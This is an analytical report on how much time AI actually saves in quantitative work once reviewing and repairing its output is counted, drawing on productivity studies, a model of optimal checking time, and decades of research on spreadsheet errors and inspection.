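In trials in other occupations, AI's effect on speed and quality depended on the task. In Lijo's summary of the published experiments, people with AI finished a writing task in 40% less time and got better marks. Physicians who used it took about two minutes longer per case but reasoned better. Management consultants who used it on a task chosen to be beyond the AI system's abilities were faster but more often wrong. All these experiments used AI systems that are now old.

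### Checking that somebody else does

Most of these measurements cover only the time of the person who uses the AI system, so they miss the time colleagues spend on mistakes like those in the careless analyst's brief. Workday's 37% is more useful for estimating that time than for measuring checking, because it is based on the hours people said they spent repairing AI output from others.

In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't advance the task. According to Accounting Today, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. Much of it passed between colleagues of equal rank, but 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% from managers to their teams. Recipients judged what counted as workslop, so some of it may have been ordinary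 bad work that they blamed on AI.

Becker and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement. After a colleague had reviewed their code, programmers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes when AI had been allowed and 9.7 minutes when it had not. The difference of about five minutes was not statistically significant, but if it is real, a study that ended at the first finished draft would have missed it. The researchers did not count the reviewer's own time. If AI-assisted code took longer to review, the total slowdown for the project was more than 19%.

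Two papers from 2026 describe these costs as debt. *AI Debt* (2026) uses the term for the work of correcting material that someone produced with AI faster than they validated it. Like financial debt, this work can grow if nobody deals with it. It often falls to someone other than the person who produced the material, such as a judge, teacher, manager or client.

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use a narrower idea, verification debt, which is the checking someone still has to do before relying on a result, whether or not the result turns out to be right. An unchecked idea creates this debt only when someone builds on it instead of treating it as provisional.

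For example, an AI system might suggest 4% annual growth in demand for a spreadsheet forecast, and the analyst leaves the figure in place, planning to look it up later. A colleague links a staffing plan to the forecast, and the finance team links a budget to the staffing plan. Checking the 4% on the first day might have taken ten minutes. If it proves wrong a month later, the analyst, the colleague and the finance team all have to revise their work, and by then nobody may remember that the number came from an AI system.

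Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures how large the debt usually is, but they explain why even a well-run trial can overstate the saving. The Department for Business and Trade interviewed six colleagues of Copilot users. The colleagues had noticed no improvement in productivity, although many of the users believed they were saving time. The sample is too small to settle anything, but it was a good idea to ask the recipients, because they find out whether the sender checked.

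### The range for quantitative work

| Study | Task | Was checking timed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Office work | No; people estimated time spent fixing others' AI output | Repairs equal to 37% of claimed savings |
| Foxit | Document work | No; people estimated it | 16 minutes a week gained by executives, 14 lost by other staff |
| Suh and Oh | All occupations | No | 3.8% less working time; 11.8% less on problem-solving and data analysis |
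| Department for Work and Pensions | Routine office tasks | No | 19 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | Data analysis | No; users said only whether it took more or less time than usual | 0.6 hours saved per task |
| Department for Business and Trade, observed | Excel analysis | Only as part of the total | 22% longer and less accurate |
| Becker and colleagues | Programming | Yes; 9% of working time | 19% longer, or 24% more total hours |
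| METR, follow-up | Programming | Only as part of the total | 18% less time for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones |

Only one of these studies timed checking separately, and the programmers in it lost time overall, so there was no saving for checking to consume. Survey estimates of the share of the saving spent on checking range from Workday's 37% to more than 100% for Foxit's ordinary staff, but for the reasons above, none is a safe planning figure.

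The net effect on total time is easier to bound. In timed studies of 2025 tools, people using AI ranged from about a fifth slower to about a fifth faster. GPT-5's results on GDPval imply a saving of 11% to 28% with expert review included. For a properly checked quantitative model, a reasonable range for that generation of tools is therefore from 20% more time to 30% less. New, self-contained models are probably nearer the 30% saving, and changes to large existing models nearer the 20% loss.

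Today's AI systems are much better, so the whole range should be higher. The GDPval arithmetic gives a saving of more than half if experts accept GPT-5.5's drafts as often as graders rated them at least equal to a human's. That is plausible for some tasks, but it assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. None of these studies measured a saving that large on checked quantitative work.

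## How much checking is worth doing?

Nobody catches every mistake, and a reviewer who tried to would eventually spend more time looking for errors than the errors could waste. Checking nothing is fastest but passes every mistake on to somebody else. Lijo works out where to stop between these extremes in the same paper that defines time saved and escaped defects. The calculation needs little more than school algebra, and its core comes from a theory of searching that Bernard Koopman wrote for the US Navy in 1946.

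### The cost at which AI stops paying

An AI system that saves time and lets through no extra defects is worth using, and one that wastes time and lets through more defects isn't. When an AI system saves time but lets through more defects, the answer depends on what a defect costs. Lijo doesn't assume a cost, because a wrong figure in a board paper matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. Instead, the paper calculates the cost at which the decision changes:

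break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes for each extra defect. It is worth using if dealing with an escaped defect takes less than ten hours of everyone's combined time. Health economists make a similar calculation when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings.

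*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that provides the numbers for this calculation. The researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a spreadsheet and interview notes about a made-up company, and asked which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it.

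| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Break-even defect cost | – | 49 minutes | 47 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, which works out to about 47 minutes saved for each additional wrong answer (11.5 / 0.245). Using GPT-4 on this task therefore saved time overall only if someone could discover and undo a wrong recommendation in less than 47 minutes. That is less than ten minutes longer than the whole task took by hand, and a company that had invested in the wrong brand would need far longer to recover.

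The wrong answers were probably also harder to notice. Graders who had not been told the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even among the wrong ones.

GPT-4 is now very old, and we can't infer how often AI fails in consulting from a task chosen to make GPT-4 fail. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work, so we can tell that it helped without calculating a break-even cost.

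### A limit on the speedup

Someone who has already measured both time and defects can calculate the break-even cost. Deciding in advance how long to check requires some theory, starting with the earlier formula for time on the clock:

T = P + L + V + q × s × R

P, L and V are the minutes of specifying, waiting and checking, and the last term is the expected repair time. Since repair time can't be negative, the speedup on a task that takes H minutes by hand is at most

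H / (P + L + V)

The 3.6x limit for GPT-5 on GDPval is an example of this. Lijo and *The Novelty Bottleneck* both compare it to Amdahl's law in computing, which holds that the part of a job that can't be made faster limits how much faster the whole job can get.

In an invented example, an analyst would need 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, to build a financial model by hand. Specifying the model for an AI system and waiting for the draft takes 75 minutes, a 16x speedup before checking. Even if the draft is perfect, spending two hours checking it limits the speedup to 6.2x, and spending a full eight-hour day limits it to 2.2x.

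### When to stop checking

The right checking time depends on three more numbers. In the example, a reviewer needs 60 minutes on average to find a defect if there is one. Lijo calls this average κ (kappa). Repairing a defect once it is found takes R = 30 minutes. If the reviewer misses a defect, several people have to redo work that relied on the model, which takes c = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, in total.

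Lijo assumes that each minute of review has the same 1-in-κ chance of exposing a defect that is still hidden. The chance of missing the defect therefore shrinks by the same proportion every hour. After V minutes it is e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718. In the example, the reviewer has a 37% chance of missing the defect after one hour, 14% after two and 5% after three.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. Finding the defect now saves c − R minutes, since the repair replaces the later damage. The chance of finding it in the next minute is the chance that the draft still contains a defect, divided by κ. The reviewer should therefore stop when

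chance that a defect remains × (c − R) / κ = 1

Rearranging this gives the remaining risk at which checking stops being worthwhile, which Lijo calls q† ("q dagger"):

q† = κ / (c − R) = 60 / 5,970 ≈ 1%

A draft starts with a chance q of being defective, and V minutes of checking reduce this to q × e^(−V/κ). Setting that equal to q† and solving for V gives the best checking time, V*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

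V* = κ × ln(q / q†)

If q is already below q†, the best checking time is zero. The table shows the example for AI systems of different quality.

| Chance that the draft is defective | Checking | Total time, with repair | Speedup | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 204 minutes | 288 minutes | 4.2x | 1% |
| 10% | 138 minutes | 216 minutes | 5.6x | 1% |
| 3% | 66 minutes | 141 minutes | 8.5x | 1% |
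| 0.3% | None | 75 minutes | 16x | 0.3% |

If AI drafts are wrong 30% of the time, proper checking reduces the speedup from 16x to about 4x. Defects that checking misses add only about an hour of later work per model on average, so AI would save time even if hand-built models never contained a serious defect. If more than 1% of hand-built models contain one, AI-assisted models are both faster to build and more reliable.

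Nobody knows the cost of an escaped defect precisely, but the best checking time grows only with the logarithm of that cost, so errors in the estimate do limited harm. If the true cost is twice the estimate, the reviewer should check for about 42 minutes longer. A reviewer who relied on the estimate and stopped too early would lose only about 18 minutes per model on average, counting the later damage.

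### Faster but not cleaner

In the first three rows of the table, the AI system's error rate falls by a factor of ten, but the share of escaped defects stays at 1%. This is because the reviewer stops checking at a level of remaining risk that depends on how hard defects are to find and how much they cost, not on how many drafts contain them. With better drafts, the reviewer reaches that level sooner. The finished work improves only when the AI system's error rate falls below q†, at which point the reviewer has no reason to check.

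Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time, 2.3 × κ (138 minutes in the example), as long as checking is still worthwhile. If mistakes are serious enough, going from 99% to 99.9% correct is therefore as useful as going from 90% to 99%, although the benchmark score rises much less.

A team can let fewer defects through by making them easier to find. Suppose the AI system puts the source next to every input, and this halves κ to 30 minutes. If drafts are wrong 30% of the time, checking then takes 123 minutes instead of 204, and escaped defects fall from 1% to 0.5%. Reducing the AI system's error rate from 30% to about 9% would save as much time but let through as many defects as before.

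Nobody has tested this on people, but *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured something related on financial documents. When AI systems gave answers without stating their confidence, a reviewer couldn't tell which to skip and had to check them all. When the systems had to cite a source and state their confidence for each answer, the reviewer could skip the half with the highest stated confidence and still aim for no more than 1% of answers being wrong.

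Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, as a team would have to. The 1% limit held in 17 of 20 setups, so the threshold would sometimes have let too much through. On summaries of real fund documents, the stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### The cost of trusting too much

The best checking time depends on the error rate, so a reviewer who misjudges it will check for the wrong length of time. For example, a reviewer might think a draft has a 3% chance of being defective when the chance is 30%.

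| | Knows it is 30% | Believes it is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 204 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Time until handover | 288 minutes | 147 minutes |
| Escaped defects | 1% | 10% |
| Expected later cost | 60 minutes | 603 minutes |
| Total | 348 minutes | 750 minutes |

The over-trusting reviewer appears to save 141 minutes but loses 402 once the extra time needed later is included. A study that stopped timing at handover would report a speedup of 8.2x for this reviewer and 4.2x for the reviewer who judged the draft correctly.

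Someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task, provided they still do some checking. That is 6.7 × κ minutes for a tenfold underestimate, compared with only 1.4 × κ for a tenfold overestimate, because the extra checking catches some additional defects. Lijo concludes that anyone who has to be wrong about an AI system should "be wrong in the paranoid direction".

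That is good advice for drafts that are often wrong, but when drafts are nearly good enough to leave unchecked, overestimating the error rate wastes more time than underestimating it. Lijo's figure for over-trust applies only when the true error rate is more than ten times q†. In the example, with a true error rate of 3%, a reviewer who believes it is 0.3% skips checking and loses 54 minutes on average, while one who believes it is 30% loses 84.

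Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the consultants' wrong answers to a tendency to over-rely on GPT-4's analysis. Lijo points out another possible explanation, which is that people who judged GPT-4's reliability correctly but had little to lose from a mistake would also have checked very little. The consultants did have incentives to do well, which favours Harvard's explanation, but no real client would have suffered from a bad recommendation. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told people how often GPT-4 failed on the task, could distinguish between these explanations.

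### When somebody else pays for the mistake

Lijo's equations assume that the reviewer cares about every minute lost to an escaped defect, including other people's. If an analyst bears only a tenth of that loss, c is 600 minutes from the analyst's point of view, and q† rises to 10.5%. The analyst will then check a draft with a 30% error rate for 63 minutes and let through a defect in about one model in ten. These results are almost the same as the over-trusting reviewer's, but this analyst already knows the draft's error rate, so telling them about it would change nothing.

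*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, weighing the benefit of success against the effort. The employer gains more from a right answer and loses more from a wrong one than the worker does. In the model, workers do best by either handing over the whole task or doing it all themselves, so a small change in a worker's skill or in the AI system can abruptly change how the work gets done.

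As a result, a better AI system can make the work worse, even if the worker is rational and knows how accurate the system is. Suppose a worker gets a task right 75% of the time by hand and can't spot AI errors. A right answer is worth 14 units more to the worker than a wrong one, and the worker would give up 2.5 units to avoid the effort of doing the task by hand. If the AI system is right 50% of the time, delegating loses the worker an average of 3.5 units in correct answers, which is more than the 2.5 saved in effort, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI system improves to 65%, delegating loses only 1.4 units, so the worker delegates and the share of right answers falls from 75% to 65%.

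Huang and colleagues also applied their equations to 38 cases of one clinician reading chest X-rays. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases, and the AI system did so in 37%. With the AI system's help, the clinician took 32% less time and matched the experts in 40% of cases. On these numbers, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI system's errors. This example uses one person's data, but it shows that someone can be better than an AI system at a task and still be poor at correcting its errors.

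### Earning the right not to check

A team can stop checking once it has established that the AI system's error rate is below q†. A benchmark score isn't enough to establish this, because error rates differ so much between tasks. One AI system in Ahuja's tests got 93% of all answers right but only 32% of those on reconciling account balances.

The direct way to decide whether to drop the checks is to check a series of drafts thoroughly and see whether they are all clean. If the true error rate were 1%, about 5% of teams would still see 297 clean drafts in a row by luck, so a team that sees 297 can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. In general, if dropping the checks is justified only when the error rate is below q†, a team needs about 3 / q† clean drafts in a row before dropping them.

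A team that builds one such financial model a week would need almost six years to produce 297 drafts, and it would have changed its AI system many times by then. Even an AI system that easily met the standard, with an error rate of 0.3%, would have only a 41% chance of producing 297 clean drafts in a row. The rule also assumes that the audits find every defect. If they find only half, the team needs about twice as many clean drafts. Few teams will therefore ever have enough evidence to stop checking when mistakes are expensive.

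Low-stakes work needs fewer audits. If an escaped defect wastes 600 minutes instead of 6,000, q† is 10.5% and 27 clean audits are enough. For a routine weekly report that several people each produce, a team could complete those audits in a month or two and then reasonably stop.

### Where the assumptions fail

Lijo, the paper's only author, works on an AI product. The search mathematics is decades old and anyone can check the algebra, so the main doubt is whether real checking fits the paper's assumptions. Lijo has tested the predictions only on an AI reviewer, which usually checked either everything or nothing.

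The assumption that a draft contains at most one defect is clearly false for large spreadsheets. If every formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a workbook with 1,000 formulas will have about ten errors. The equations still work if we replace q with the expected number of defects, provided that the reviewer can find each one independently. With ten defects as serious as the one in the example, checking takes 414 minutes and repair another 300, so the speedup is only 1.5x. This is a harsh case because ten defects would rarely all be that serious, but it shows that repair can add a lot of time when a draft has many errors.

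The amount of checking also depends on the size of the task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes that the human effort spent on specifying, checking and correcting grows in proportion to task size. If so, a better AI system reduces the effort per decision, but a workbook twice as large still takes twice as much effort. The paper acknowledges that automatic tests would stop checking effort from growing in proportion to task size.

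The assumption that reviewers search steadily is another simplification. Some defects, like GiveWell's outdated bed-net assumption, stay hidden however long the reviewer looks, because the reviewer is using the wrong method. If 2% of drafts contain such a defect, the share of escaped defects in the example rises from 1% to 3%, and only a different kind of check can reduce it. Lijo also tried two other search patterns. The logarithmic rule failed in both, but over-trusting reviewers were never slower and never let fewer defects through.

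Searching may also get less effective as defects become rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where well under 1% of cases contain a target. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate AI output can therefore cost more to verify. It cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI gets more accurate.

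These were searches of images, and nobody knows whether people who check spreadsheets show the same effect. If they did, and searched for as long as before, the change from 7% to 30% would mean that κ had more than doubled. In the example, if a better AI system reduced the error rate of drafts from 30% to 3%, the reviewer would then stop after 40 minutes and let through 2.2% of defective models instead of 1%, so the work would be faster but less reliable.

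### Busy teams

Lijo's equations treat each task separately, but an extra hour spent reviewing one spreadsheet delays the next. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) account for this delay by modeling a team's work as a queue.

In the main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks have an error that gets past review and later takes the same team more than two hours to correct. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But the occasional long job delays everything behind it, so the average wait depends on both the average task time and how much task times vary.

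If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the formula in the paper gives an average wait of 33 minutes before the team starts on it by hand, and 42 minutes if the team uses AI. The work itself takes nine minutes less with AI, so the total time is about 93 minutes either way. AI shortens the wait only when at least about three new tasks arrive every four hours. With nine tasks every ten hours, AI reduces the average wait from about five hours to three.

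Bartolucci and Vivo derive the same logarithmic rule for checking as Lijo, but their stopping point also rises with the value of the reviewer's time. If every minute of checking at the end of the financial year counts as three because other work is waiting, q† in the example rises from 1% to about 3%. A reviewer should then pass a draft with a 3% error rate unchecked, although the same draft would deserve an hour of checking in a quiet month. Difficult and unusual cases often arrive in the same busy weeks. In one of the paper's simulations, reviewers checked drafts with at least an 11% chance of error, but when risky drafts became more common, they checked only those with at least a 33% chance.

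## How often are hand-built spreadsheets wrong, and how many errors do checkers find?

An analyst who uses Lijo's equations to decide how long to check an AI-built financial model may still miss a serious defect in about 1% of models. That is an improvement only if hand-built models contain serious defects more often. Researchers have studied this since the 1980s by having people build spreadsheets in laboratories and by auditing ones that organisations already use.

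### Errors per cell

In a typical laboratory study, participants build a spreadsheet to solve a written business problem. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can find every error. They usually report the cell error rate, which is the share of cells (usually formula cells) that contain an error. They count an error only in the cell where it starts, not in later cells that it makes wrong.

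Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averaged 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone, and got a cell error rate of 3.9%. In four large collections of code inspections in industry, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of program lines. Panko thinks the rates are similar because people get 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial mental steps wrong, whatever the task.

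Most of the participants were students, so professionals might do better. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment that found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience building spreadsheets. But the experienced group had only 17 people, and their error rate was 1.1%, half the undergraduates' 2.2%. Experience may well help, but the experiment was probably too small to show it.

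People also underestimate how likely they are to make spreadsheet errors. In another experiment that Panko describes, the median participant put the chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% of participants had made one. When the researchers later asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

### Errors per spreadsheet

In a field audit, outsiders examine a spreadsheet that is already in use. Panko combined audits of 85 spreadsheets, most of which were done by accounting or consulting firms. The auditors spent several days on each spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of them. Their methods varied: a team of three read one spreadsheet cell by cell, for example, while another auditor rebuilt two in a financial modelling language.

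The share of spreadsheets found to be wrong depends heavily on what counts as an error. Panko's earlier summary reported errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Most of the 367 came from a British tax study that counted only errors large enough to increase the tax bill, and it found such errors in 11% of its spreadsheets. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if its results were off by at least 5%, but still found that 91% were wrong. Its clients may have sent it the spreadsheets that worried them most.

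Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) argue in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* that averages of such studies are unreliable because most of the studies barely explain how they defined or looked for errors. They also found a mistake in an earlier version of Panko's average. It included 30 spreadsheets with a cell error rate of 6.9%, but that figure was the share of formulas about which auditors had raised "issues" in a first version, which developers then revised six times on average before finishing.

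Without those 30 spreadsheets, the average cell error rate falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, but the share of spreadsheets with at least one error falls only from 94% to 91%.

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes a better-documented audit by the same researchers, covering 50 working spreadsheets. Students and recent graduates trained by the researchers ran two checking programs on each spreadsheet, investigated anything suspicious and then read the remaining formulas. They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets and in 1.79% of the 270,722 formula cells. Many of these errors were numbers typed directly into formulas, which is risky but may give the right answer. Without them, the error rate is about 0.9% of formula cells.

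That figure is probably too low. The auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and could not ask its builders what a formula was for. They sometimes accepted a suspicious formula when they weren't sure it was wrong.

Newer papers still rely on these old measurements. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) repeat a range of 1% to 5% from research published by 2008. They also studied 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures between 1995 and 2026. Ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling caused 71 of them and occurred in every period, but we can't tell from press reports whether such mistakes have become rarer per spreadsheet.

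### How small rates add up

If each formula has a chance p of being wrong, and a spreadsheet has n unique formulas, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of formulas are wrong, a spreadsheet with 150 unique formulas has a 78% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 350 has a 97% chance. Spreadsheets of this size are common. The median spreadsheet in the audit by Powell and colleagues had 1,294 formulas, of which 105 or 193 were unique, depending on which program counted them.

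Error rates are best measured per unique formula, because people write a formula once and copy it down a column, along with any error in it. The average error in that audit affected ten cells. Many studies don't specify whether their rate is a share of all cells, formula cells or unique formulas, so a "1% error rate" can mean different things.

The calculation also assumes that an error in one formula doesn't make an error in another more likely. In practice, errors cluster in the work of careless builders and in confusing layouts. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, confirmed 117 errors in 25 spreadsheets, an average of 4.7 each. Nine of the spreadsheets had none and one had 44. If the errors had been spread at random over spreadsheets of equal size, each spreadsheet would have had about a 1% chance of having none. Some of the spreadsheets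 were much larger than others, which explains part of the unevenness.

When errors cluster, fewer spreadsheets contain one, but the total number of errors doesn't fall. If 1% of unique formulas contain an error, spreadsheets with 350 unique formulas have 3.5 errors on average.

### How much the errors matter

The study of 25 spreadsheets is also the best evidence on the size of errors in money terms. Five organisations each supplied five spreadsheets. Two researchers audited each one separately, discussed every suspicious formula with the person who had built it, corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the results changed.

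Less than a third of the suspicious items (117 of 381) turned out to be errors. Of these, 47 didn't change any results, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the right number. The other 70 errors were in 11 of the 25 spreadsheets. Most of those 70 changed a result by less than 10%, but the largest changed one by more than $110 million.

On this evidence, 64% of the spreadsheets contained an error and 44% contained one that changed a number. Serious errors are rarer. According to Powell and colleagues, consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko in 2003 that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. This is only an estimate from interviews, but it is well above the 1% that remains after the recommended checking in the financial model example.

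The organisations didn't seem to take the most care where the most money was at stake. A spreadsheet for scheduling nurses and doctors was nearly perfect, although a mistake in it would have done little harm. Spreadsheets that a large financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were extremely complex and error-prone. All five spreadsheets from a small consulting firm had no errors, so organisations can do much better than average.

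These audits mostly test verification. Powell and colleagues found no practical way to check the data in most spreadsheets, and they knew an audit could not show whether the builder had set up the right problem.

### What inspectors find and miss

Inspection means reading a model formula by formula to look for errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average. They then inspected it again in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

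The groups found no new errors when they met. Every error on a group's list had already been found by a member working alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Three people who work separately and combine their lists would therefore do at least as well. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, which studied 59 data processing professionals, similarly found that the most effective methods for checking computer programs used pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings.

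In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of spreadsheet errors, according to Panko. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) compares this with proofreading. People catch about 85% to 95% of typing errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that produce a real word, such as "love" for "live". Spreadsheet errors are more like the second kind, because a wrong formula usually produces a number that looks like any other.

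Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students found 56% of them. They found 69% of the errors where the builder had the right plan but typed or pointed to the wrong thing, but only 48% of those where the plan was wrong. Faulty plans accounted for 81 of the 97 errors.

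Omissions can be especially hard to find. If a company has ten major costs and the builder forgets one, the other nine rows can all be correct, and nothing on the sheet shows that a row is missing. An inspector has to know the business well enough to notice.

Inspection also covers only the version that the inspector read. In *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) asked five graduate students what would happen to a sum if someone inserted a row directly above the cells it adds up. None knew that the sum would leave out the new row. So adding a region to a forecast after the inspection can make a correct total wrong, even if nobody touches its formula.

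### Why a second inspector finds less

Panko's groups of three missed 17% of the errors because people tend to miss the same ones. If every error were equally easy to find, three inspectors who each found 63% would together miss only 5% (0.37³).

Suppose each inspector had an 85% chance of finding each of five easy planted errors and a 25% chance of finding each of the other three. One inspector would then find 62.5% of the errors on average, and three would find 84% between them, which is almost exactly what Panko observed. The table applies these invented chances to a workbook with ten errors.

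| Inspectors | Errors left if all are equally hard to find | Errors left if some are harder |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Two | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Three | 0.5 | 1.6 |

In the more realistic column, the second inspector finds only 40% of the errors the first one missed, because the first has already found most of the easy ones. A team that assumed the two inspections were independent would expect 1.4 errors to remain, but there would be 2.3. Two inspectors with similar training probably miss even more of the same errors, so it makes sense to choose a second inspector who knows different things, such as someone from the department that supplied the data.

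### Hours and software

Inspectors miss more errors when they read faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites a study of computer code in which inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% when they read 200. Panko suggests reading 100 to 200 lines an hour in sessions of at most two hours. At the suggested speed, one person could read 193 unique formulas in one to two hours, though nobody has established the best speed for spreadsheets.

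Professional audits take much longer, partly because the spreadsheets are larger and the auditors have to learn what each one is for. Aurigemma and Panko report that PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam typically took 25 to 75 hours to audit a moderately sized spreadsheet. Panko's own commercial inspections used teams of three to five and took about 50 hours per person, or 150 to 250 hours in total.

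These figures help to estimate κ, which in Lijo's equations is the average time a reviewer needs to find a given defect. A reviewer who searches for κ minutes has a 63% chance of finding it, which is also the share of errors that Panko's students found. For a spreadsheet, κ is therefore roughly the length of one careful inspection. The 60 minutes in the financial model example is plausible for a fairly small workbook but far too low for one that takes professionals a week. κ also rises as the search continues, because reviewers find the easy errors first.

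Checking software can reduce these hours only for some types of error. Aurigemma and Panko describe a study by Anderson in which 65 people and 11 programs looked for the same 15 planted errors. The people had almost seven years of spreadsheet experience on average.

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Sum of values that should not be added | 17% | 0% |
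| Formula with the wrong range of cells | 57% | 9% |
| Formula that leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Average of all 15 | 37% | 27% |

Software did far worse on the 97 errors that students had made themselves. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run Excel's error checker and a program called Spreadsheet Professional on the spreadsheets. These five already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether the software had usefully flagged them. They judged that it had in five of 970 cases, or 0.5%.

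In the audit of 50 working spreadsheets, by contrast, software led the auditors to more than four fifths of the errors they found. That share includes errors that a person would also have found, because the auditors ran the software first. Many of the errors were typed-in numbers, which a program can easily detect. The auditors also used a feature that the students did not test, a colour-coded map that shows which formulas are copies of each other. A cell that breaks the pattern stands out, and the map gave few false alarms.

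Automatic flags were less reliable. Powell and colleagues found that 90% of Spreadsheet Professional's flags were false alarms and that it missed 64% of the wrong cells. The map is worth using because it takes little time, but a software report with no flags is weak evidence that a spreadsheet is right.

### The checking nobody did

Software companies have long accepted that programmers make mistakes, and they budget for finding them. According to Panko, programmers spend 25–40% of their development time on testing, and several rounds of it reduce the share of lines with errors from 2–5% to 0.1–0.3%. He recommends that companies spend a similar share of development time testing important spreadsheets, where such testing is extremely rare. Most of the builders Powell and colleagues interviewed had not tested their spreadsheets at all, and they most often cited time pressure as the reason they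 had not built better ones.

Some of that neglect was sensible, since more than half of the 25 spreadsheets had no error that changed a number, but it is hard to defend for the tax calculations.

This history affects how we should judge the time that AI saves. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to build a workbook with 200 unique formulas, 2% of which are wrong. With an AI system, specifying the workbook and waiting for the draft take one hour, and the draft has just as many errors. Each inspector reads 50 formulas an hour and so needs four hours. One inspector finds 63% of the errors and three find 83%, as in Panko's experiment. Leaving out repair time, the results are:

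| | Total hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, unchecked | 10 | 4 |
| By hand, three inspectors | 22 | 0.7 |
| With AI, one inspector | 5 | 1.5 |
| With AI, three inspectors | 13 | 0.7 |

If a team used to check nothing and now has three people inspect every AI-built workbook, its work will take 30% longer than before. But meeting the same standard by hand would have taken 22 hours, so AI saves nine hours. With one inspector instead of three, the team would spend half as many hours as it used to and still leave fewer than half as many errors as before.

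## What mistakes do AI systems make in quantitative work, and who can catch them?

The error rate of AI drafts depends heavily on the task, although the comparison of inspection teams assumed that an AI draft contains as many errors as a hand-built workbook. AI systems now do some simple quantitative jobs almost perfectly, but they often get complete financial models wrong.

### From copying figures to building models

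Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap AI system, write 140 short briefs like the one the two analysts needed. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from filings newer than the system's training data. Haiku made no mistakes in the 140 briefs, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.1% of such briefs contain an error.

Building a financial model from scratch is much harder. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 101 such tasks, giving them instructions, inputs and a list of questions that the finished model should answer. The researchers estimated that the hardest task would take an experienced modeller 33 hours.

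The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and follow nearly all of the 100-plus rules of good practice, such as stating units and keeping the main assumptions in one place, so some failed workbooks would still be useful. But even on accuracy alone, agents scored below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

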